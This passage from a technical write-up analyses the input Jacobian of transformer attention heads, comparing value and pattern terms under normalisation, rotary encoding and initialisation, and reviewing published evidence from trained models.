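$$W_{OV}\, C_2 W_{QK}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.412 & -0.412 \\ -0.103 & 0.103 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It responds only to the component of a nudge along $(1,\ -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with a gain of 0.601, so a nudge along $(1,\ 1)$ has no effect. This reading direction comes entirely from $C_2$ and lies along the line joining the two tokens.

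*Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (Bao, Hataya and Karakida, 2024) gives a case in which we can learn something about a head's behaviour from a spectrum. If tokens follow a random walk and the softmax is linearised, only a few tokens contribute noticeably to the training gradient when the eigenvalues of a certain matrix have a nonzero mean and a small variance. That matrix is $W_{QK}$ times the covariance of the random walk's steps, so its eigenvalues depend on the data as well as the weights. Eigenvalues also have a sign, which we can't recover from the singular values. If we change $W_{QK}$ from $\ln 3 \cdot I$ to $-\ln 3 \cdot I$ in the two-token head, its singular values stay the same, but token 2 now places $3/4$ of its attention on token 1 and $1/4$ on itself.

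One can also decompose the data directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) computes the covariance between queries and keys over pairs of tokens that match in some property and subtracts the covariance over pairs that don't, holding other properties constant. The top singular vectors of the difference give the directions that encode the property. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the squared Frobenius norm estimates how many dimensions the property occupies. These directions reflect real inputs, but one must first choose the property to look for.

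### Where normalisation turns them

All the reading directions so far apply to normalised vectors. For a nudge to the raw residual stream, the block must also be multiplied on the right by the Jacobian of the normalisation step. For RMSNorm, this Jacobian removes almost all of the nudge's component along the token's own raw vector and rescales the rest.

Suppose that the raw vector of token 1 is $(1, 0)^\top$ and that normalisation divides a vector by its length, which is RMSNorm up to a constant factor. With respect to the raw vector, the block for token 1 then becomes

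$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.412 \\ 0 & 0.022 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.412 \\ 0 & 0.022 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The head now responds only to the second axis, even though $W_{OV}$ reads the first four times as strongly. Most of this response comes from the pattern term.

In a real model, normalisation removes only one of hundreds of directions (two with LayerNorm). A reading direction $v_m$ hardly changes if it is almost perpendicular to the token's raw vector, but nearly disappears if it points along that vector. After normalisation, the reading directions are generally no longer perpendicular to each other, so they aren't singular vectors of the value term with respect to the raw vector. The writing directions can change too, because the strongest response may now be along a different combination of the $u_m$.

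The singular vectors that a study reports for a head depend on two conventions. Franco and Crovella fold the normalisation's learned constants into $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$, which stretches some input coordinates more than others and so changes the singular values and vectors. They and Ahmad and colleagues also absorb the biases by appending a constant 1 to every token vector. A nudge never changes that constant, so only the other $d$ entries of each reading vector matter for the Jacobian. Once we drop the extra entry, the vectors no longer have length one and needn't be perpendicular. Anyone comparing published singular vectors with a computed Jacobian has to use the same conventions for both.

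## How are the two terms computed in a real model?

Neural network libraries such as PyTorch compute derivatives automatically by applying the chain rule to every step of the model. To get only one of the two terms, we treat part of the head as a constant, using the operation called "detach" in PyTorch. A detached quantity keeps its value, so the head's output stays the same, but no derivative passes through it.

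### Detaching one factor at a time

The head's output is $h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j = W_V x_j$ is the value of token $j$. If we detach the pattern $A$ and differentiate $h_i$ with respect to $x_k$, the gradient flows only through the values, which gives the value term. Detaching the values instead gives the pattern term. The pattern depends on $x_k$ through both the queries and the keys, so we can isolate the queries' contribution to the pattern term by also detaching the keys, and vice versa.

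| Treated as constant | Derivative that remains |
|---|---|
| nothing | the full block $J_{ik}$ |
| the attention pattern | value term |
| the values | pattern term |
| the values and the queries | key part |
| the values and the keys | query part |

The detach has to come after the multiplication by $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, because detaching the shared input $x_k$ would remove all the parts at once.

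Fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the whole pattern, so there is no $A$ to detach. Detaching both the queries and the keys gives the same result, because the pattern depends only on them.

The formulas for the backward pass show what each detach removes. Let $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ be the averaged value at position $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of some loss with respect to it. The notes *Attention Backward Pass* derive the gradients that reach the value, key and query of token $k$, which are

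$$\sum_i A_{ik}\, g_i, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_i E_{ik}\, q_i, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_j E_{kj}\, k_j, \qquad \text{with } E_{ij} = A_{ij}\, g_i^\top (v_j - o_i).$$

The gradient at $x_k$ is the sum of the gradients at its value, key and query, multiplied by $W_V^\top$, $W_K^\top$ and $W_Q^\top$ respectively. Each detach removes one of these three contributions. $E$ holds the derivatives with respect to the scores. Each of its rows must sum to zero, which is a useful test of hand-written code.

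### Checking the result

The value term and the pattern term should add up to the full Jacobian, apart from rounding error. Checking this sum catches a misplaced detach, but not a mistake that affects all the runs equally, such as a missing mask. To catch that kind of mistake, we need to compare the Jacobian with a finite difference on the original model. We nudge one token's input vector, run the head again and divide the change in the output by the size of the nudge.

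Nudging in both directions and taking half the difference is more accurate, because the second-order errors cancel. In the original two-token head, the exact response at token 2 to a nudge of token 1 along the second axis is $(0.2060,\ 0.0440)$. A one-sided difference with a step of 0.01 gives $(0.2066,\ 0.0455)$, while the two-sided difference matches the exact response to four decimal places. A very small step reduces accuracy, because the two outputs share nearly all their digits and rounding error dominates the difference. Large models usually run in 16-bit number formats, which are too coarse for this test, so 32 or 64 bits are safer.

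*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* checks its formulas with both automatic differentiation and finite differences, in work on GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Two further checks take almost no extra work. The first token in a language model can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. Its pattern term must therefore be exactly zero, and its block of the Jacobian must equal $W_{OV}$. For the second check, we record the attention pattern and impose it on the nudged run. This makes the head linear, so the finite difference must equal the value term for a step of any size.

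### Matrix-vector products and their cost

Automatic differentiation returns the product of the Jacobian with a vector, not the Jacobian itself. A Jacobian-vector product, $J\delta$, is the change in all the outputs per unit of movement along one input direction $\delta$. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) computes it in forward mode, which calculates the derivative of each intermediate quantity alongside its value. Reverse mode, the method used in ordinary training, gives the vector-Jacobian product $u^\top J$, which is the sensitivity of one combination of outputs to all the inputs.

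If $\delta$ is a unit nudge to entry $m$ of token $k$, then $J\delta$ contains column $m$ of the block $J_{ik}$ for every query $i$. So $d$ products give all the blocks for one source token, and $nd$ products give the whole Jacobian. For a head with 2,048 tokens and $d = 768$, that is about 1.6 million products. Each one takes on the order of $n^2 d_h + n d\, d_h$ operations, about as many as running the head. Storing the blocks on or below the diagonal as 32-bit numbers would take about five terabytes.

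For a single head, the formulas take much less computation. The norm of the value term is $A_{ik}\|W_{OV}\|_F$, which can be computed for every pair of tokens from one matrix norm and the attention pattern. The norm of the key part is $A_{ik}\|W_O(v_k - o_i)\|\,\|r_i\|$. Expanding the squared length of $W_O(v_k - o_i)$ leaves only dot products between vectors of dimension $d_h$, so computing the norm for all pairs takes on the order of $n^2 d_h$ operations, the same as computing the attention scores. The query part takes more computation because it requires the attention-weighted covariance between values and keys, a $d_h \times d_h$ matrix for each query, for a total on the order of $n^2 d_h^2$ operations.

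We can therefore compute the exact Frobenius norm of each term for every off-diagonal block without building the blocks. These formulas don't apply to a Jacobian across several layers, so there we need an estimate.

### Estimating a norm with random probes

Hutchinson's estimator uses the link between the Frobenius norm and random noise. Draw a probe vector $v$ whose entries are independently $+1$ or $-1$. The product of two different entries averages to zero, and the square of each entry is 1, so

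$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jv\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[v^\top J^\top J v] = \operatorname{tr}(J^\top J) = \|J\|_F^2.$$

One Jacobian-vector product gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm, and averaging over several probes makes it more precise. To get the norms of separate blocks, we have to restrict each probe to one source token. If we probe all the tokens at once, the expected squared length of the output at position $i$ is the sum of the squared norms of all the blocks in row $i$.

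The probe can also go on the output side. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) prefers this for classifiers because the backward pass can reuse the results of an earlier forward pass, while PyTorch's forward-mode function runs the model again. Maiorca and colleagues, who needed estimates for whole networks, used 8 probes at each of 128 output positions in one comparison, or 1,024 probes per document.

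The number of probes needed depends on the matrix. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) found a negligible difference between one probe, three probes and the exact norm, but it used the norm as a training penalty on a small image classifier. Training averages the noise over many steps, which a measurement on one text does not do. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) also uses a single probe per training step and notes that each estimate has considerable variance.

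The noise also differs between the two terms. With one Gaussian probe, the standard deviation of the estimated squared norm is about 18% of the true value for a matrix with 64 equal gains, and 141% for a rank-one matrix such as the key part. Eight probes reduce these figures to about 6% and 50%. Probes with entries of $\pm 1$ are about as accurate, but much more accurate when the one input direction that affects a rank-one matrix's output lies almost along a coordinate axis. For a rank-one matrix, about 68% of single-probe estimates are too low, so a small sample can easily make the key part look weaker than it is. Within one layer, the exact formula is better.

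*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) avoids derivatives. It adds Gaussian noise with small variance $\sigma^2$ to the input and divides the average squared change in the output by $\sigma^2$. For the value term, we would do the same with the attention pattern frozen.

We can estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $J$ and then by $J^\top$ to turn it towards the direction with the largest gain. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) recommends the Lanczos algorithm instead because it makes better use of the same kind of products in a similar running time. For a single source token, neither method is necessary because the spectral norm of the value term is $A_{ik}$ times the largest singular value of $W_{OV}$, and the spectral norm of the key part equals its Frobenius norm.

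### Rotary position encoding

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed, as *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes. The rotations don't depend on the token vectors, so the detach procedure stays the same. But $W_{QK}$ differs for each distance $\tau$ between the two tokens, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes it as $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$.

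These matrices don't share one set of singular vectors, and even their singular values can differ. Suppose $W_Q = W_K = \mathrm{diag}(2,\ 0.5)$. Without a rotation, the product is $\mathrm{diag}(4,\ 0.25)$. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

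whose singular values are both 1. The head strongly prefers one direction at distance zero and has no preference at the other distance.

Sanyal and colleagues nonetheless use the unrotated matrix as a stand-in. They point out that the rotation acts inside the head's $d_h$-dimensional space, so it can't raise the rank above $d_h$ or make the head read input directions that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ don't already read. In Llama-2-7B, their method marked layers 8 to 11 as redundant, but not layers 4 to 7. Deleting the lowest-ranked pairs of singular vectors in layers 8 to 11 raised the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 5.47 to 5.58, while deleting pairs in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. So the stand-in helps to find redundant layers, but this doesn't make its singular vectors correct for tokens some distance apart.

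Because the key-reading direction varies with distance, a common shift of the sources can change the pattern, and the key parts for one query no longer sum to zero in general. The query part becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, W_{OV} \sum_{l \le i} A_{il}\,(x_l - \bar{x}_i)\,\big(W_Q^\top R_{(i,l)} W_K\, x_l\big)^\top,$$

where $R_{(i,l)}$ is the rotation for that pair of positions. We can't pull $W_{QK}$ out of this sum, so the covariance $C_i$ no longer appears as a separate factor. A component that all the sources share can now affect the query part, because the rotations turn it into a preference for certain distances. Sanyal and colleagues describe the same effect in the scores, where the shared component acts as a fixed positional bias instead of cancelling in the softmax.

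Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the unrotated entries' contribution to the score doesn't depend on position. In those models, $W_{QK}$ is the sum of a fixed matrix and one that varies with distance.

### Normalisation before the head

Let $z_k$ be the raw residual-stream vector. RMSNorm turns it into $x_k = \sqrt{d}\, z_k / \|z_k\|$, once we fold its learned constants into the weights and ignore the tiny number that prevents division by zero. Its Jacobian is

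$$N_k = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|z_k\|}\left(I - \frac{x_k x_k^\top}{d}\right),$$

and the block with respect to the raw vector is $J_{ik} N_k$. The same matrix multiplies the value term and the pattern term on the right, so the split remains exact.

The factor $\sqrt{d}/\|z_k\|$ cancels in the ratio of the two terms' norms, but the projection in the brackets can still change the ratio because it doesn't affect both terms equally. In the key part, the projection shortens the key-reading direction by removing its component along $x_k$. Since $r_i^\top x_k$ is the score $s_{ik}$, the squared length falls from $\|r_i\|^2$ to $\|r_i\|^2 - s_{ik}^2/d$. The key part therefore shrinks most for the sources with the largest positive or negative scores.

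The divisor also links features that the head would otherwise read separately. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that if a vector is the sum of a position part and a word part, changing the word part changes the vector's length and so rescales the position part. A nudge can therefore affect the head even in a direction that neither $W_{OV}$ nor $r_i$ reads. They note that some studies of model internals ignore this effect because the layer is linear apart from its scale. Treating the divisor as a constant reduces $N_k$ to a multiple of the identity, which removes the projection from both terms.

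### Normalised queries and keys

Some models normalise the queries and keys themselves, after $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The score is then no longer a fixed matrix between two token vectors, because each side has its own divisor. If RMSNorm turns the key $k_k = W_K x_k$ into $\hat{k}_k$ and the query into $\hat{q}_i$, the key-reading direction becomes

$$r_{ik} = \frac{1}{\|k_k\|}\, W_K^\top \left(I - \frac{\hat{k}_k \hat{k}_k^\top}{d_h}\right) \hat{q}_i$$

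if we leave out the learned constants and rotations. A nudge that only lengthens the key leaves its score unchanged. The query part gains a similar projection, so a nudge that only lengthens the query leaves the whole pattern unchanged.

The value term stays the same under this scheme. Menary and colleagues study a variant that also normalises the values, which replaces $W_{OV}$ in the value term with $W_O$ times the Jacobian of that normalisation times $W_V$. This Jacobian depends on the source token, so the value term no longer has the same singular vectors on every text.

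### Shared keys and values, and masks

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Each head still has its own $W_Q$ and its own part of the output matrix, so the formulas for a single head don't change. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that rotary encoding works as before because all heads use the same rotations, so the model rotates each shared key once and stores it.

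Because all the query heads in a group share the same $W_V$, the sum of their value terms has rank at most $d_h$, however many heads the group contains. For example, a layer with 32 query heads, 8 groups and $d_h = 128$ has a total value term of rank at most 1,024. With separate values for every head, the limit would be 4,096. Detaching a shared key also removes the key part for every head in its group. To study one head, we should either differentiate that head's output alone or give it its own copy of the keys and values before detaching anything.

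A causal mask leaves $n(n+1)/2$ of the $n^2$ blocks. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) works out how the mask affects each route. A token's value and key can affect its own position and all later ones, while its query affects only the scores in its own row. A sliding-window mask, which limits each query to the most recent tokens, also removes the more distant blocks.

### Choices that change the answer

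Two people can apply all this correctly to the same head and still disagree about which term is larger. One reason is the choice between the Frobenius and spectral norms, as the two-token head showed. Neither norm shows how far the terms cancel. For that we need their inner product, because

$$\|J_{ik}\|_F^2 = \|V\|_F^2 + \|P\|_F^2 + 2 \operatorname{tr}(V^\top P),$$

where $V$ is the value term and $P$ the pattern term. For token 1 in the original two-token head, the norms are 0.354 and 0.291, but the whole block has a norm of only 0.327, because the inner product is negative. Random probes can estimate the inner product too, as the average of $(Vv)^\top(Pv)$, provided that both terms use the same probes.

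Diagonal and off-diagonal blocks need to be reported separately. Only the diagonal blocks contain the query part, and a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,048 of them among 2.1 million blocks, so a plain average over all blocks hides the query part almost completely. For a layer's output rather than a head's, *A Mixture-Gated Theory* adds the identity matrix from the residual stream to both the value term and the full Jacobian so that they remain comparable.

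Summing over heads before taking the norm can give a different answer from averaging the norms of single heads. For the value terms in OPT-1.3B, Maiorca and colleagues found that the norm of the sum was 28% of the sum of the norms, or 46% with the key parts included. Orthogonal blocks with the same norms would give 30% and 46%, so most of the gap between these percentages arises because the key parts make a few heads much larger than the rest. In TinyLlama-1.1B, by contrast, the value terms of different heads partly cancelled, giving 22% against 26% for orthogonal blocks. Yudin and colleagues bound the spectral norm for all heads by adding up the norms of the single heads, so their bound doesn't reflect such cancellation.

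A report should also state whether the derivative is with respect to the vector before or after normalisation, whether the normalisation's divisor was allowed to vary, and which directions and positions the measurement covers. *A Mixture-Gated Theory* compares architectures using nudges in only 64 random perpendicular directions and two prompts per model, and it warns against extending those results to the full space.

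Finally, it matters whether we average the Jacobians or their norms. Attention weights are never negative, so the value terms of one head, which are all positive multiples of the same matrix, can't cancel across texts. The key parts can. Suppose that in a second text, token 1 of the two-token head is $(-1,\ 0)^\top$ instead of $(1,\ 0)^\top$. The attention weights and the value term stay the same, and the key parts for the two texts are

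$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.206 \\ 0 & -0.206 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.206 \\ 0 & -0.206 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each has a norm of 0.291, but their average has a norm of only 0.206. If we average over the sources of one query in a head without rotary encoding, the key parts with respect to the normalised vectors sum to zero, so they disappear from the average. An averaged Jacobian is the right choice if we want to use one fixed linear map in place of the head on many texts. To measure how strongly the head responds through each term on a typical text, we have to compute the norms first and then average them.

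## Which term dominates in practice?

No published study seems to compare the norms of the two terms head by head in a trained language model, even though the exact formulas for source tokens take about as much compute as the attention scores. For untrained models, we can calculate which term is larger. With a common initialisation, the value term is larger on average over random nudges to a source token. The pattern term is larger for the most effective nudge to a source token, and much larger for nudges to the attending token. For trained models, the evidence is indirect. It shows that the key part is substantial in OPT-1.3B, but does not establish its size in most other models.

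### Untrained models

We might expect the value term to dominate at the start of training, when the weights are small and random. If $W_{QK}$ were zero, all the scores would be zero and each query's attention would be uniform over its $n$ sources. The pattern term would vanish, because both of its parts contain $W_{QK}$, and every block would equal $W_{OV}/n$. Small random weights should come close to this case, with small scores and nearly uniform attention.

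Whether it does depends on how small the scores are. For a source token, the ratio of the key part to the value term in the Frobenius norm is $\|W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)\|\,\|r_i\| / \|W_{OV}\|_F$. A random $W_{OV}$ has no preferred input direction, so it stretches the deviation $x_k - \bar{x}_i$ by about $\|W_{OV}\|_F/\sqrt{d}$, its root-mean-square gain over all directions. The ratio is then approximately

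$$\frac{\|r_i\|\,\|x_k - \bar{x}_i\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

After normalisation, the entries of a token's vector typically have size 1. If the tokens are unrelated, the deviation has length about $\sqrt{d}$, and the ratio is about $\|r_i\|$. Since $s_{ij} = r_i^\top x_j$, $\|r_i\|$ is also the standard deviation of the query's scores. The value term is therefore larger in the Frobenius norm if this standard deviation is below 1.

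*Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used initialisation that draws the weights from a normal distribution with variance $2/(5d)$. Each entry of a query or key then has variance 0.4, and the scores have standard deviation 0.4, so the key part is about 40% as large as the value term. Many models also shrink $W_O$ at the start, but this scales both terms equally.

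The key part is larger than the value term in the spectral norm, although it is smaller in the Frobenius norm. Takase and colleagues train a 1.7-billion-parameter model with $d = 2{,}304$ and heads of dimension 96. A random $W_{OV}$ of this shape spreads its gains over 96 directions, so its spectral norm is about 1/7.5 of its Frobenius norm. The key part's two norms are equal, and its Frobenius norm is about 0.4 times that of the value term, so its spectral norm is about $0.4 \times 7.5 = 3$ times that of the value term.

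The diagonal block also contains the query part, $W_{OV}\, C_i W_{QK}^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$, which doesn't shrink like $1/n$ when attention is uniform. The table below gives approximate ratios for the last token of a 2,048-token text, assuming that the tokens' vectors are independent and vary equally in all directions.

| Block | Part | Frobenius norm relative to the value term | Spectral norm relative to the value term |
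|---|---|---|---|
| Any source token | key part | 0.4 | 3 |
| The attending token | query part | 25 | 40 |

The diagonal block is only one of 2,048 blocks in its row. If we pool the squared Frobenius norms over the row, the key parts together have 0.4 times the norm of the value terms, and the query part has 0.55 times. The query part grows relative to the value terms as the text gets longer. Under the same assumptions, its squared norm is $0.16\,(1 + n/d)$ times their pooled squared norm, so it overtakes them at about 12,000 tokens.

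Tokens in a real model are correlated. If every pair of vectors has correlation $\rho$, the key part is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - \rho}$ and the query part by $1 - \rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the key part falls to about 13% of the value term in the Frobenius norm and about the same size in the spectral norm. The query part is still 2.5 times as large as the diagonal value term in the Frobenius norm.

### Published calculations for initialisation

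Takase and colleagues carry out a similar calculation in an appendix. They study why the loss of large models sometimes jumps during training, and they bound the spectral norms of the layers' Jacobians to find out what keeps gradients small. With uniform attention and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for the entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, their bound for one head, before multiplying by $W_O$, is

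$$\|J_{ik}\|_2 \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma}{n}\big(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{d_h}\big)}_{\text{value term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(\delta_{ik} + 1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\,\sigma^3 \sqrt{d^3 d_h}}_{\text{pattern term}}.$$

The value term is proportional to $\sigma$ and the pattern term to $\sigma^3$, because the value term contains one of these weight matrices and the pattern term contains three. Halving $\sigma$ therefore halves the value term and divides the pattern term by eight. This supports the expectation that the value term dominates when the initial weights are small enough.

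At the usual $\sigma$, however, the pattern term is larger. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, it is about 150 times the value term for a source token. Most of this gap comes from an error in the derivation, which drops a factor $\delta_{ik}$ between two lines and so gives source tokens a contribution that belongs only to the diagonal block. With the factor restored, the pattern term is 6.5 times the value term. Half of the remaining gap comes from the bound treating the average of all the value vectors as being as long as a single one, although the random vectors mostly cancel. Correcting this too brings the ratio to about 3, as in the table.

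*MSign* (2026), which proposes an optimizer for preventing unstable training, also bounds the value term and the attention-pattern term separately. Neither pair of bounds alone shows which term is larger, because one bound may be much looser than the other.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) study what happens when the tokens' vectors become alike in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*. Earlier work had shown that attention layers without residual connections drive all the vectors towards a single one, a state called rank collapse. Noci and colleagues show that ordinary residual connections only delay this in an untrained model. As layers are added, the average correlation between tokens still tends to 1 unless each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of layers.

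Under complete rank collapse, the pattern term is zero, and Noci and colleagues prove that the gradients of the loss with respect to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are also zero, while the gradient with respect to $W_V$ remains nonzero. For partial collapse, they calculate how the gradients depend on the correlation between tokens. With 512 tokens of dimension 512, their formulas give a gradient of the layer's output with respect to $W_Q$ that is about 1.4 times as large as the gradient with respect to $W_V$ when the tokens are uncorrelated, but about 150 times smaller when the correlation is 0.9.

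These are derivatives with respect to weights, but Noci and colleagues also bound the Jacobian with respect to the inputs. Their bound on its expected squared Frobenius norm has two pieces, one from the value matrix and one that is a multiple of the squared norm of the tokens' covariance. The second piece omits some of the key part, which also grows with any component that all the tokens share. With two tokens at 101 and 99 in one dimension, weights of variance 1 and uniform attention, for example, the bound is 18, but the expected square of a single key part is about 2,550. The error doesn't affect the case of identical tokens, where both parts of the pattern term vanish.

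The calculations also assume uniform attention, which Noci and colleagues prove only in the limit of an infinite head dimension. In their simulations with dimensions of about 512, the formulas were still a good approximation. But their initialisation uses larger query and key weights than the one Takase and colleagues describe. With normalised inputs and a head as wide as the residual stream, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1 instead of 0.4. The key part would then be about as large as the value term in the Frobenius norm. So whether the value term dominates at the start of training depends on the scale of the initial weights.

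One of their experiments suggests that an undersized attention route can hold back training. They trained German-to-English translation models with plain stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike the Adam optimizer, doesn't rescale each parameter's gradient. A model with scaled residual connections and no normalisation layers reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of 32.79. Also multiplying the attention scores by a constant, which changes the size of the query and key gradients, raised this to 35.69. The standard model trained with Adam reached 35.39.

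An untrained model can also start in entropy collapse, the opposite extreme from rank collapse, where each query attends to a small, fixed set of tokens whatever the input. Models that start in either state fail to train, and *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) maps the range between them for a 60-layer BERT model. Both failures tend to suppress the pattern term, rank collapse because the tokens are alike and entropy collapse because the softmax is saturated. A model that trains successfully therefore probably starts with a non-negligible pattern term.

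### Attention weights and measured sensitivity

The most extensive evidence from trained models comes from Maiorca and colleagues. For each token of a document, they multiply the attention weight each head gives it from each later position by the norm of the vector the head copies from it, $\|W_{OV}\, x_k\|$, then sum over all heads and positions. They call this sum, which requires no derivatives, the token's marginal attention.

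They compare it with the token's influence on the model's output, which is the sum of the norms of the Jacobian blocks from the token's input embedding to the logits (the numbers the model turns into next-token probabilities). They estimate these norms with random probes. Before comparing the two quantities, they convert them to ranks and remove the average effect of a token's position, since early tokens can influence more of the text than late ones.

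In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation between influence and attention multiplied by $\|W_{OV}\, x_k\|$ averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. Without that factor, the correlation was 0.534. Comparing the multiplied attention for one document with the influence for another reduced the correlation from 0.635 to 0.022, so the agreement is specific to the text.

A high correlation with marginal attention does not by itself show that the value term dominates. Marginal attention is built from $A_{ik}$ and $W_{OV}$, the only factors in the value term, but $A_{ik}$ also multiplies the key part. If a head's Jacobian consisted entirely of key parts, its blocks would still tend to be larger for the tokens that receive more attention.

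The improvement from 0.534 to 0.635 is ambiguous for a similar reason. The Frobenius norm of the value term is $A_{ik}$ times $\|W_{OV}\|_F$, which doesn't depend on the token's vector. The factor $\|W_{OV}\, x_k\|$ varies between heads and between tokens. Its variation between heads may stand in for $\|W_{OV}\|_F$, but its variation between tokens is closer to the length $\|W_{OV}(x_k - \bar{x}_i)\|$ in the key part. Weighting the attention by $\|W_{OV}\|_F$ alone would help separate these explanations.

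The correlation seems to be partly a property of the text. Maiorca and colleagues also measured the influence of each token in four Mamba models, which process text without attention, and compared it with the average unweighted marginal attention of many transformers. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same test. Mamba models have no value term or pattern term, so part of the agreement must arise because some tokens matter more than others for predicting the text, whatever the architecture.

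The remaining disagreement does not measure the pattern term either. A rank correlation of 0.635 leaves about 60% of the variance in the ranks unexplained, but the Jacobian covers the whole network, including the feed-forward layers, the normalisation steps and the paths through several heads in succession. The random probes also add noise.

### What the heads' combined norm reveals

More direct evidence comes from the test that Maiorca and colleagues used to see whether the heads of a layer cancel each other. As described earlier, it divides the norm of the heads' summed blocks by the sum of their separate norms:

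$$\kappa = \frac{\big\|\sum_h J^{(h)}_{ik}\big\|_F}{\sum_h \big\|J^{(h)}_{ik}\big\|_F}.$$

They computed this coefficient, $\kappa$, for the value terms alone and again with the key parts included. If the heads' blocks are orthogonal, as they approximately are in most of these models, $\kappa$ depends only on how unequal the heads' norms are. It is $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$ for 16 heads with equal norms and rises towards 1 as one head increasingly dominates.

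For two orthogonal heads with value terms of norm 1 and no key parts, the coefficient is $\kappa = \sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$. If one head gains a key part of norm 2, orthogonal to its value term, its norm rises to $\sqrt{5}$ and $\kappa$ rises to 0.76. But if both heads gain such a key part, their norms are equal again and $\kappa$ returns to 0.71, even though each key part is twice as large as its head's value term. So although a shift in $\kappa$ is evidence of a sizeable key part, we can't infer from an unchanged $\kappa$ that the key parts are small.

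A shift in the coefficient also implies a minimum size for the key part. If the key part were never more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the value term, adding it would multiply each head's norm by a number between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$, so the coefficient for orthogonal heads could grow by a factor of at most $(1 + \epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$. In OPT-1.3B, this coefficient rose from 0.295 to 0.459, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.22. The same argument applies to the spectral norm, for which Maiorca and colleagues also report the corresponding figures. The last two columns of the table give the resulting minimum sizes, which the key part must reach in at least some heads and blocks.

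| Model | $\kappa$, value terms only | $\kappa$, with key parts | Minimum key part ÷ value term, Frobenius | Minimum key part ÷ value term, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.283 | 0.458 | 22% | 38% |
| Pythia-410M, trained | 0.382 | 0.448 | 7% | 19% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.216 | 0.226 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.387 | 0.395 | under 1% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, untrained | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0% | 2% |

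These minimums are very conservative, because they allow the key part to add directly to the value term in some heads and subtract directly from it in others. A rank-one matrix can't do either very well if the value term's gains are spread over many directions. If the two are orthogonal within each head, the norm grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}$. The shift in OPT-1.3B then requires a key part about 1.2 times as large as the value term in some heads, even in the Frobenius norm. The corresponding ratios are 0.58 for the trained Pythia model and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The coefficients combine many pairs of tokens, so a few pairs can't account for the shift in OPT-1.3B unless their blocks are much larger than the rest. The figures don't identify the heads responsible.

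We can infer almost nothing about the size of the key part in Qwen2.5-0.5B from its small shift, because large key parts can leave $\kappa$ almost unchanged. This probably happens in the untrained Pythia model. Takase and colleagues list Pythia among the models that use the initialisation described above, so its key parts should be up to 40% as large as its value terms in the Frobenius norm, yet including them leaves $\kappa$ unchanged to three decimal places. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* points out that the heads of an untrained model share nearly the same attention pattern, and each has its own independent random $W_{OV}$. Their key parts are therefore similar in relative size, and adding them leaves the heads about as equal as before.

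The spectral version of the coefficient does fall in the untrained model, from 0.138 to 0.117. This fits the calculation that the key part has a larger spectral norm than the value term at initialisation. Each head's strongest response then lies along a single direction, and these directions hardly overlap between heads, so the responses reinforce each other less.

Adding the query part to the diagonal blocks lowers $\kappa$ slightly in every trained model, for example from 0.395 to 0.376 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The query part evidently makes the heads' norms more equal in those blocks. We can't calculate the size of the query part from this drop without knowing how much weight the diagonal blocks have in the average.

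### The spectra of whole layers

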